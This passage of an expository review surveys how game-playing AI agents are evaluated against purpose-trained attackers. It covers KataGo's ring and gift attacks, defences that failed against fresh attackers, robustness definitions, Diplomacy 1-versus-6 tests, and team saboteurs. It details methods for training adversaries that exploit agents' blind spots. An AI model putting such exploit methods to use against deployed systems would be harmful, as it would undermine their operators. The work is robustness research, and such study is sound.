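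Papers also differ in which point of the attacker's training they report. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, trains a separate attacker for each team the agent can play and bases its exploitability score on the highest win rate the attacker achieves. Dewey and colleagues tested their Liar's Poker attackers every 5,000 steps over 1,000 rounds and averaged the last ten tests. The highest score is closer to the worst case but more likely to be inflated by luck, unless the evaluator tests that version of the attacker again. Dewey and colleagues also attacked Solly at several stages of its training. The attackers won about 1 unit a round from a version with 10,000 steps of training and less from later versions, so attackers can reveal progress that would not show in the self-play reward curve.

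A purpose-trained attacker's win rate stops being useful for comparing policies when every policy loses to its attacker. Ding trained policies for the fighting game Street Fighter with five multi-agent methods, then trained PPO attackers against the highest-rated policies from each, separately for the left and right side of the screen. The attackers' average win rates ranged from 88% to 100%, though the policies differed widely in ordinary matches. On the left side, the best policy from league training, the method behind AlphaStar, had an Elo rating of 1,682, while the best from independent learners had 1,082. A gap of 600 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 97% for the higher-rated policy, but the attackers beat the two policies 94% and 96% of the time.

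Ding concludes that the multi-agent methods can improve robustness, because a policy trained only against the game's built-in opponent lost 99% of games to its attackers. The evidence for this is slight, since the differences are a few points and results vary by up to five points between seeds. There is stronger evidence that all of these policies are easy to exploit, and human players confirmed it by beating them fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks. To distinguish between policies that all lose this often, an evaluator could report how many training steps the attacker needs to win half its games.

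## Go programs against purpose-trained attackers

The robots in those contests moved worse than people do, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. Researchers can test this in Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs.

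In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Touching stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one.

KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the tree. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without any search plays like one of the hundred best players in Europe, and that with 4,096 visits a move it is much stronger than any human.

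### Training the attacker

As with the robots, the victim's network stays fixed and only the attacker learns. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker a KataGo-style network with random starting weights and changed its search. When a normal Go program searches, it uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The attacker uses the victim's network for those moves instead. It can run that network on any position but can't read the weights.

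In the faster version of this search, the simulated victim chooses moves directly from its network, without searching. An exact version runs the victim's full search for every simulated reply, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. This is impractical against a victim with 4,096 visits, so the main results use the faster version, even though it models the victim incorrectly.

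An attacker that started with random play would lose every game to KataGo and learn slowly. The attacker therefore trained first against an early KataGo network, moved on to later ones whenever it won often enough, and then faced the final network with more and more search.

A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it was set to use. After 20.4 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), the attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

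A new attacker, trained against the patched program, exploited a weakness that was much harder to fix. It won all 1,048 games against patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits a move. Against the unpatched program with 4,096 visits, it won 97.3%. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million visits a move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%.

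### The group that KataGo misjudges

The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties. An amateur would easily do so, but KataGo usually doesn't. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

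KataGo's developer has suggested that the network determines whether a group is safe by a local procedure that fails on large rings. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. To locate the mistake, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on a ring with its activity on a nearly identical position in which one stone breaks the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed those same channels in a similar way. These findings help locate the error but don't explain why millions of self-play games did not correct it.

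The weakness extends beyond one memorised sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then used its strategy without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Two other superhuman programs have the same weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

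### Exploiting a weakness or playing better

An attacker could beat KataGo simply by being better at Go. That would be an impressive training result, but it wouldn't reveal a particular flaw in KataGo. To distinguish better overall play from exploiting a flaw, Wang and colleagues looked for a non-transitive cycle. Their attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. A player who was better than KataGo overall would beat the amateurs too. This cycle is easier to interpret than the one among the robots because both players in Go have the same task.

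A cycle is good evidence of exploitation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. The human expert who beats KataGo presumably beats most amateurs too, so there is no cycle, even though the wins depend on the same trick. Handicap games give better evidence in this case. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, which ordinary skill can't explain, because a human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

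### Three numbers behind a win rate

An attacker's win rate against KataGo is incomplete without the victim's search budget. The same attacker won 100% of games against KataGo without search, 97% at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. By choosing which figure to report, a developer can make the program look more robust or an attacker can make the attack look more dangerous.

The attacker's own search budget matters because any decent program gets stronger with more search. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker 600 visits a move. It did best with between 128 and 600, and more search didn't help, which is another sign that it wasn't winning by out-calculating KataGo. Visits are only a rough measure of compute, though. The attacker's network is much smaller than KataGo's, but about half of its visits use KataGo's network to predict a reply, so its 600 visits take about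 as much compute as 300 of KataGo's.

The last number is the attacker's training compute as a share of the victim's. Without it, someone could train a copy of KataGo for twice as long and call the result an attack. But a percentage alone can be misleading. Wang and colleagues put their attacker's 2,223 GPU-days at 14% of KataGo's training compute, whereas Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the same attacker at 10% for the same network. The percentage fell because the estimate of KataGo's training compute rose from about 15,900 GPU-days to 21,700.

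The percentage also depends on whether it includes the training of an older attacker that the new one was built from. One later attacker took 3,671 GPU-days in total, or 9% of the compute used to train its victim, but 3,378 of those days were spent training the older attacker it started from. The new training took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7%. Someone starting from nothing would need the full 3,671 GPU-days, while someone who already had the older attacker would need only 293, so evaluators should publish both figures in GPU-days.

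### Approximate best response on AlphaZero

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues attacked a private replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. They used approximate best response, the same method as in their poker attacks. It combines a learned network with a tree search in which the victim's own policy supplies the victim's moves. In poker, the search also has to guess the victim's hidden cards, using the probabilities that the victim's policy implies. Go has no hidden information, so the search doesn't need that step, which makes the attack very similar to the one on KataGo.

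Wang and colleagues report that the attack on AlphaZero won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. We can't tell from the 65% here and the 97% against KataGo which attack is better, because the victims and their search budgets were different. But the attack's success against AlphaZero shows that the problem isn't limited to KataGo's code.

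Both results put a lower bound on exploitability. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and let the players alternate colours. Perfect players' results as Black and as White then cancel out, so the value of the game is 0. An attacker with win rate *w* proves that

$$\text{exploitability}\ge w-(1-w)=2w-1$$

A win rate of 97% gives a bound of 0.94 out of a possible 1, and 65% gives 0.30. A win rate below 50% gives a negative bound, which is useless because a copy of the victim would already win half its games. Such an attack can still reveal a flaw, because a program that plays poor Go should almost never beat KataGo, and even a 40% win rate would need explaining.

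### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. The table gives their main results and budgets. Every attacker used 600 visits a move, and its share of compute includes inherited training.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's | Attacker's win rate |
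|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, attack with a two-stone gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring attack | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Same pair | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring attack | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Same pair | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Same pair | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
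| Vision transformer, ring attack | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

KataGo's developer began using hand-made positions in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started with a ring attack already under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further, with 8% of the compute used for the defence, and its win rate rose back to 92%. They report the 92% in their introduction without a visit count, so the results in the table are more informative.

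The researchers also trained an attacker from an early checkpoint that hadn't yet discovered rings, hoping to find something new. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, and a group the attacker had lost comes back to life. This "gift attack" worked well at 512 visits and less well with more search.

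In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0%, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues responded with the 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning mentioned above, and the resulting ring attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

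The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all eight attackers from earlier rounds. The ninth attacker, trained for longer than the others, won 42% of games against it even at 65,536 visits.

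The ninth attacker had an advantage because it descended from attackers that had played every earlier version of the victim. So Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker that had never seen the intermediate versions. It found another ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with slightly under 5% of the victim's compute, a total that includes the compute used to train the attackers the victim practised against. The attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find them all about equally easy to defend against, but the hardened KataGo had not learned a defence that carried over from one attack to another.

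The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at normal Go. The original network beat the hardened one in 66% of games when each used 4,096 visits.

The third defence tested whether convolutional networks cause the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a vision transformer from scratch, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly, without passing information through the points in between. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the transformer just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to a fine-tuned ring attacker.

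That attacker's compute was 467% of the transformer's, a high figure partly because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training. Fine-tuning the attacker took about 409 GPU-days, and the rest of its compute came from earlier training. Since the transformer is vulnerable too, convolution isn't necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only plays its equal may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

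### Known attackers and fresh ones

Each defence looked good against old attackers and poor against new ones:

| Victim | Older attacker's win rate | Newly trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits |
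| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In three of the four rows, the new attacker faced a victim with much more search, which should have made its task harder. The second row, where search was equal, gives the clearest comparison. The retrained robot runner showed the same pattern.

Even a new attacker can make a program seem more robust than it is if the attacker's training goes badly. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the KataGo versions they had trained to beat, so those versions seemed robust. The ninth attacker later beat all those versions, even at high search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

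Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more hopeful result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Wang and colleagues' original attacker beat a purely convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%. But Ju, Wu and colleagues trained no new attacker against either network, so the 23.9% corresponds to the transformer's 2.5% in the table above, not its 78%.

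Their test also started with a ring on the board, so it measures how well each network handles the danger, but not how often an attacker could create it. The 720 games came from only 24 openings, each played 30 times. The published margins of about three percentage points seem to have been calculated as if all 720 games were independent, so they are probably too narrow, although a drop of 46 points would most likely still exceed the corrected margins.

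### Three meanings of "robust"

Whether the defences helped depends on what robustness means, and Tseng and colleagues give three definitions.

A program is *human-robust* if it never loses through a blunder that a person would avoid. In the precise definition, an all-knowing observer decides when a person of ordinary skill should take over from the program, so the person doesn't have to predict where it will go wrong. The program fails if the person could then reliably and deliberately get a much better result. All the defended programs fail this test, because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring or decline to give two stones away.

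*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a victim π and a tolerated success rate *p*, it can be written as

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\tau}\left\{C(\tau):\ \Pr(\pi_\tau\text{ beats }\pi)\ge 1-p\right\}$$

where τ is a way of training an attacker, π_τ the attacker it produces and *C*(τ) its compute cost. The attacker may use no more compute per move than the victim. Nobody can try every τ, so an experiment gives only an upper bound. For the KataGo that went through nine rounds, playing with 512 visits, an attack that wins 81% of the time costs at most 1,401 GPU-days, because Tseng and colleagues trained one for that. A cheaper attack may exist.

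*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as the program searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. The defended programs needed more search to beat their strongest attackers than to beat their own copies.

A program can do well by one definition and badly by another against the same opponent. The separate attacker won 81% of games against the hardened KataGo at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. KataGo's search therefore corrects this mistake quickly, but the attack took little compute to train and an amateur would not have fallen for it.

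### What the defences achieved

The best argument for the defences is that they increased the compute needed to beat KataGo at high search. The original attacker kept winning as KataGo's search increased. The separate attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits, and another new attacker also failed at high search. The ninth attacker succeeded at high search, but the whole line of attackers leading to it took 7,337 GPU-days, more than three times as many as the original. One attacker against the December 2023 network formed almost the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because training had ruled out the alternatives.

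Fixing a known weakness also takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help most.

But attacks have not needed more compute after every patch. Fine-tuning an attacker took 1,098 GPU-days against the December 2023 network and only 293 against the May 2024 one, which had more defensive training. The later attacker also did better than the earlier one against the December 2023 network at high search. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier attacker had a slow curriculum and settled by chance on a shape that was hard to improve.

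The defence helps when KataGo runs with thousands of visits a move, but with a few hundred it may have achieved nothing against new attackers. The separate attacker was winning over 60% of games against the hardened KataGo at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to exploit the undefended program.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's May 2024 network, which was the last and strongest of its architecture at the time. KataGo had already begun releasing stronger networks of a larger type, but the team did not test these because supporting them would have required extra engineering.

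KataGo has changed a great deal since. According to its training site, it gained a much stronger large network in April 2026, and self-play began switching to transformers in late August. The site now lists a transformer as the strongest network. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they can't reveal a weakness all the networks share.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on any of these newer networks. The earlier vision transformer's defeat is a reason to doubt that changing the architecture solved the problem, but that program was far weaker and had never trained on ring positions. The most useful next experiment would be to train new attackers against the current transformer and test them at 4,096 and 65,536 visits, the budgets used for the May 2024 network.

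## Diplomacy with one agent among six copies of another

In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, an agent can do badly because the others cooperate with each other and not with it, even if nobody has trained them to exploit it. This can't happen in Go, which has only two players.

Each player commands one of seven European powers on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Players start with three or four centres and the same number of units, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Every turn, all players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player.

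*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich there too, so the two armies block each other. If a French army in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes the province. An Italian army can cut that support by attacking Marseilles, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out.

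In the original game, players negotiate before each turn. Most of the research below uses the "no-press" version, which has no messages, so players can signal only through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit.

### From supply centres to scores

Many games end in a draw. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player with *C*ᵢ centres then receives

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, the squares are 289, 100 and 49, which add up to 438, so the scores are about 66%, 23% and 11%. Draw-size scoring, the other common system, would give each survivor a third. With one more centre, the leader would have won the game and scored 100%.

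A player's score also depends on how the others divide the remaining centres. A player with 17 centres scores 50% if a single rival holds the other 17, but 86% if six rivals share the other 17 as evenly as possible.

The choice of scoring system can noticeably change a published result. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues entered their program SearchBot in 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website. SearchBot averaged 26.6% under the scoring rules the hosts chose, mostly draw-size scoring, and would have averaged 30.9% in the same games under sum-of-squares scoring.

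The seven scores always add up to 100%, so an equal share is still 14.3%. Some powers have better starting positions than others, so this baseline holds only if the agent plays all seven powers equally often.

### Testing in both directions

In a 1-against-6 test, one copy of agent A plays against six copies of agent B. The reverse test puts one B among six As. In a two-player game with alternating seats, the reverse test would add nothing, because A's result determines B's. Both tests are needed with seven players because A and B can each score below 14.3%, an equal one-in-seven share, when playing as the single copy, so one result doesn't determine the other.

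Each of the six copies has its own return and can gain at the expense of the other five, so they are not a team. But they all use the same policy, so their habits match. If one copy tends to attack a certain province, its neighbour tends to support that attack, and the two can work together without any agreement. The lone player has no such partner, so its score reflects both how well it plays and how well its habits fit those of the other six.

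The two sides' scores also have different ranges. A lone player can score anywhere from 0 to 100%, but the six copies can average at most 16.7%, even when the lone player scores 0.

Changing the six opponents can reverse the ranking of two agents. SearchBot starts from a "blueprint", a network that imitates human players, and computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn before giving its orders. Gray and colleagues compared it with BRBot, which assumes everyone else follows the blueprint and gives the best orders it can find. BRBot exploited the blueprint better, scoring 69.3% among six blueprint players to SearchBot's 52.7%. But SearchBot did better when the two met. A lone SearchBot scored 17.2% among six BRBots, while a lone BRBot scored only 11.1% among six SearchBots.

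### DORA among agents that learned from people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA's network proposes up to 50 promising ones for each player. A search then computes an approximate equilibrium among them.

They tested DORA against three programs that had learned from human games. DipNet, an older program, only imitates people. SearchBot adds search to imitation. HumanDNVI-NPU starts from networks trained on human games and improves them by self-play, but the moves it considers during training still come from the human-trained network. The table gives the lone player's average score, with standard errors of at most 2.6 percentage points.

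| Lone player | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

HumanDNVI-NPU is clearly stronger than SearchBot. It scores 36.3% among six SearchBots, while SearchBot scores 0.5% in the reverse test.

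DORA's results are harder to interpret. SearchBot scores only 1.1% among six DORAs, which makes DORA look far stronger, but DORA scores 11.0% among six SearchBots, which is also below an equal share. DORA's shortfall is about two standard errors, so the true shortfall could be slightly larger or close to zero. An evaluator who ran only one of these two tests would call DORA either dominant or mediocre, depending on which. DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU each do very poorly among copies of the other.

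Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA again from a different random seed. One of the two resulting agents scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed. Both scores are well below the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equally strong, even though the two agents were trained by the same method.

### Incompatible equilibria

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the programs had settled into different equilibria. Suppose France and Germany can take a province from a third player only if one attacks and the other supports. Either assignment of roles is stable, because neither player gains by changing alone. But if France follows one assignment and Germany the other, both attack or both support, and the plan fails. A game contains many such choices, and a lone player may get most of them wrong.

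In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. It gives no such guarantee in Diplomacy, which has seven players.

Results from agents with a common starting point fit this explanation. Anthony and colleagues began every training run from a network trained to imitate human players. With their strongest method, a lone agent from one run scored 12.7% among six agents from another, close to an equal share. This result is only loosely comparable with DORA's 7.5% and 3.2%, because they used a different algorithm and a scoring rule that splits draws equally. Still, starting from human play seems to have kept the agents' habits compatible across runs.

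Further self-play also made HumanDNVI-NPU worse among SearchBots. Its score fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. Self-play normally makes a program stronger, so the most likely reason is that the agent drifted away from human habits. The table shows the 36.3% scored by the best of the three versions tested, but even the worst scored about twice an equal share.

However, part of DORA's trouble was probably weak play. Bakhtin and colleagues briefly gave another agent trained from scratch extra training with a procedure that searches for overlooked moves, and its score among six SearchBots rose from 3.5% to 8.0%. Incompatible habits alone would not explain why finding more moves helped so much.

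Weak play can't explain the match between the two DORA runs. If one run were weaker, the other should have scored above 14.3% among six copies of it, but both scored below that. Each program may have learned to evaluate only the positions that arise among its own copies, and so misjudged unfamiliar positions even where no cooperation was at stake. To test this, an evaluator could give DORA's search the orders the other six players were likely to issue, without changing how it evaluates positions. If DORA's score recovered, the problem was its wrong predictions of the others' orders.

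Nobody has shown that seven copies of DORA are in equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained attackers only against the two-player version of DORA. The evidence about separate runs comes from a single pair, so it doesn't show how often two runs will be incompatible.

### Two players, and six at a poker table

The two-player version, France against Austria, keeps the map and the huge number of possible orders but removes the need for allies. DORA played 26 games against five human players ranked between 1st and 29th on a popular website. It won 87% of the games, or 78% after Bakhtin and colleagues corrected for some of the luck.

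The correction relies on DORA choosing its orders at random from a known mixture. Suppose it plays option A with probability 60% and option B with probability 40%. After the opponent reveals its orders, A turns out to be worth 2 and B −3, so the mixture was worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. If DORA played A, it was lucky by 2, and the evaluator subtracts 2 from its result. If it played B, the evaluator adds 3. These corrections average zero, so they don't favour either side. In practice matches, they cut the variance roughly in half.

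Despite the 78%, DORA could still be exploited. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an attacker that won 90.5% of games against it, and 85.8% when DORA spent extra time during play searching for overlooked moves. This attacker had more help than the ones in the robot and Go experiments. It began as a copy of DORA's own networks, and before each turn it could sample the probabilities with which DORA would choose its orders. A simpler attacker that treated DORA as a black box won 77.0%.

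Two-player DORA therefore resembles KataGo in that it beats the best people but loses to an opponent trained specifically against it. Seven-player DORA has a different weakness, because nobody had trained the SearchBots to beat it.

Having more than two players does not always cause this trouble. Pluribus, a program by Brown and Sandholm (2019), beat human experts at six-player poker, and Bakhtin and colleagues cite it as a case where self-play was enough. Anthony and colleagues point out that poker players often fold early, which leaves only two in the hand, and that the rules forbid collusion. A poker program can therefore win without partners. In Diplomacy, a player almost always needs allies, so playing well includes fitting in with the other players.

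### Exploitability with seven players

Gray and colleagues define exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. If the same agent plays all seven powers, exploitability equals the best responder's average score minus 14.3 points.

Gray and colleagues trained attackers to estimate exploitability. SearchBot needs at least a minute per turn, which made training against it too slow, so they used a faster network that imitates it. The attackers scored at least 42% among six copies of this imitation and at least 54% among six blueprint players. Exploitability is therefore at least 28 points for the imitation and 40 points for the blueprint. Gray and colleagues argue that SearchBot is almost certainly harder to exploit than its imitation. This is plausible because the imitation plays worse, but they didn't measure it.

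An exploitability of 28 points is less severe here than in a two-player game. The attacker's gain comes from six opponents, so when it scores 42%, each of them still averages 9.7%. Exploitability also doesn't measure what two players could gain by changing together, as in the bit game, or how badly one copy would do if the other six players all played against it.

The same team invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in the programs. The experts played 35 games against six copies of each program, five with each power. Their average score was 39.1% against DipNets, 22.5% against blueprint players and 5.7% against SearchBots. They met SearchBot last with each power, so any benefit from practice should have raised their score against it.

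A low score for the intruder doesn't prove that the six are good players, though. Anthony and colleagues warn that agents could achieve low exploitability by following fixed moves and "uniting to defeat any deviator". Suppose seven copies of a program all open with the same unusual orders and attack anyone who does something else. A newcomer would be defeated, so no player could gain by deviating and the measured exploitability would be zero. But one copy among six ordinary players would treat them all as deviators, attack them all and probably lose quickly.

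Testing the program alone against six copies of another agent exposes this trick. SearchBot passes because it scored well among people on the website, who had no reason to share its habits. DORA's results look more like the imaginary program's. Every other agent scores almost nothing when it plays alone against six DORAs, but a lone DORA does no better than average against six SearchBots.

A weak attacker can also make agents look safe. Anthony and colleagues built attackers that sample the other players' likely orders and then choose the best reply to the sample. Against one of their agents, an attacker gained 0.008 with one sample and 0.129 with four, on a scale where a win is worth 1.

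### Diplodocus among people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tried to keep the benefits of self-play without the drift away from human habits. Their program, Diplodocus, plans as if each player were maximising

$$u_i(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where *u*ᵢ is the player's expected reward, τᵢ is a policy that imitates people, and *D*_KL measures how far the player's policy departs from it. A large λ keeps a player close to human habits, and a small λ lets it concentrate on winning. Diplodocus assumes that the others' values of λ vary, but uses a small one for its own orders. It therefore expects fairly human play from the others while playing more ambitiously itself.

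The researchers then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six humans. The players knew that a program was present but not which power it controlled, so they couldn't easily gang up on it. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, which gave them less reason to collude. Four programs played 50 games each. The ranks below come from Elo ratings of the 43 participants, including the programs, who played at least five games.

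| Program | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different values of λ. Both scored about three standard errors above an equal share, so they were clearly better than the average participant. The margins are too wide to conclude that they were better than the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. The second-ranked participant, a human, averaged 25% over 13 games with a standard error of 6 points. Diplodocus's lead over BRBot, this time a version trained to respond to imitated human play, is also within the margin of error. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

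DORA's 13% is much better than the 1% to 3% that some lone players scored in the tests between programs. Six different people don't share one policy, which may make it easier for a player with odd habits to do well. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and their comments supported both explanations of DORA's weakness. One wrote that it seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do", and another saw easily avoidable blunders even when it was working alone.

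All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Diplodocus repeatedly chose strategies that experienced players usually avoid. In one game it moved into an Austrian home centre early, which players of the no-message version often take as an act of war.

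To compare programs, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the six identical copies with a mixed population of eight baseline agents, so that the results would depend less on one agent's habits. Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% against this population, and DORA averaged 13%. But all eight baselines were built on human play, and five used the same planning method as Diplodocus. The population is therefore a reasonable stand-in for human players but a poor test of how Diplodocus would do among agents with other habits, such as six DORAs.

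### Language models at the table

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model for the no-message game and tested it with the 1-against-6 design. They drew the lone player and its six identical opponents from a pool of five programs, all playing without search. DipLLM averaged 23.0%, ahead of 20.8% for Cicero, Meta's program for the version with messages. DORA averaged 5.7% and DipNet 1.8%. The five programs' scores average 11.6%, below the 14.3% that an equal share among seven players would give, which suggests that the lone player is usually at a disadvantage. DipLLM also scored above 14.3% against six copies of Cicero that used search. The standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points do not include variation between training runs.

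*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose language models without fine-tuning. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The score adds the last year the player was alive to its number of supply centres, with a bonus for winning early. A model that survives to the 1925 limit with ten centres gets 1,935. This scale has no equal-share baseline. The results rank the models only as France against Devstral-Small, because the models played no other powers and no test placed one Devstral-Small against six copies of a tested model.

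Most of Duffy and colleagues' games allowed messages, but they also ran OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 without them. o3's lead was 0.65 points with messages (p = 0.79) and 3.1 without (p = 0.021). They suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours had made it reluctant to take their territory. The evidence for this is thin, because the p-values imply that the two leads differ by less than one standard error, so messages may have made no difference.

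*SPIN-Bench* (2025) also tests a language model as France, with neutral agents controlling the other six powers. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 as the opponent model and reports results separately for each power, so readers can at least see how much the results depend on the starting position.

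## A cooperative team with one hostile or selfish member

An agent with unusual habits mostly hurts itself in Diplomacy, but a member of a cooperative team can hurt everyone because the others have learned to rely on it. To measure this harm, an evaluator trains a team on a shared reward and freezes all the policies, then replaces one member or takes over some of its actions and records what the rest of the team achieves. Because the teammates are frozen, training a saboteur is a single-agent problem, as in the robot contests.

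### Four kinds of disturbance

A team member can go wrong in at least four ways:

- In a random failure, its actions are arbitrary, as if its controller had broken.
- In worst-case sabotage, it does whatever lowers the team's return most.
- A free-rider maximises its own return, and any harm to the others is a side effect.
- With corrupted observations, it is loyal and follows its usual policy, but acts on false or missing information.

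Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained StarCraft teams against one kind of attack and tested them against several, including battles with one or two units disabled. Teams that withstood the attack they had trained on often did badly against a different one.

In one comparison by Lee and colleagues, a team of eight marines fought eight opponents with one of its own marines disabled. A team that had trained with information about its teammates blanked out won 88.4% of battles, while a team that had trained with small misleading errors added to the same parts of its observations won only 38.5%. Blanking out a teammate closely resembles losing one, so the first team had in effect practised for this test. Lee and colleagues also chose some training settings using tests with a unit missing,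 which may have inflated their method's results.

### What to report

The first number to report is the loyal members' absolute return, with and without the disturbance. The drop between the two has two parts:

$$U_{\text{loyal}}-U_{\text{saboteur}}=(U_{\text{loyal}}-U_{\text{absent}})+(U_{\text{absent}}-U_{\text{saboteur}})$$

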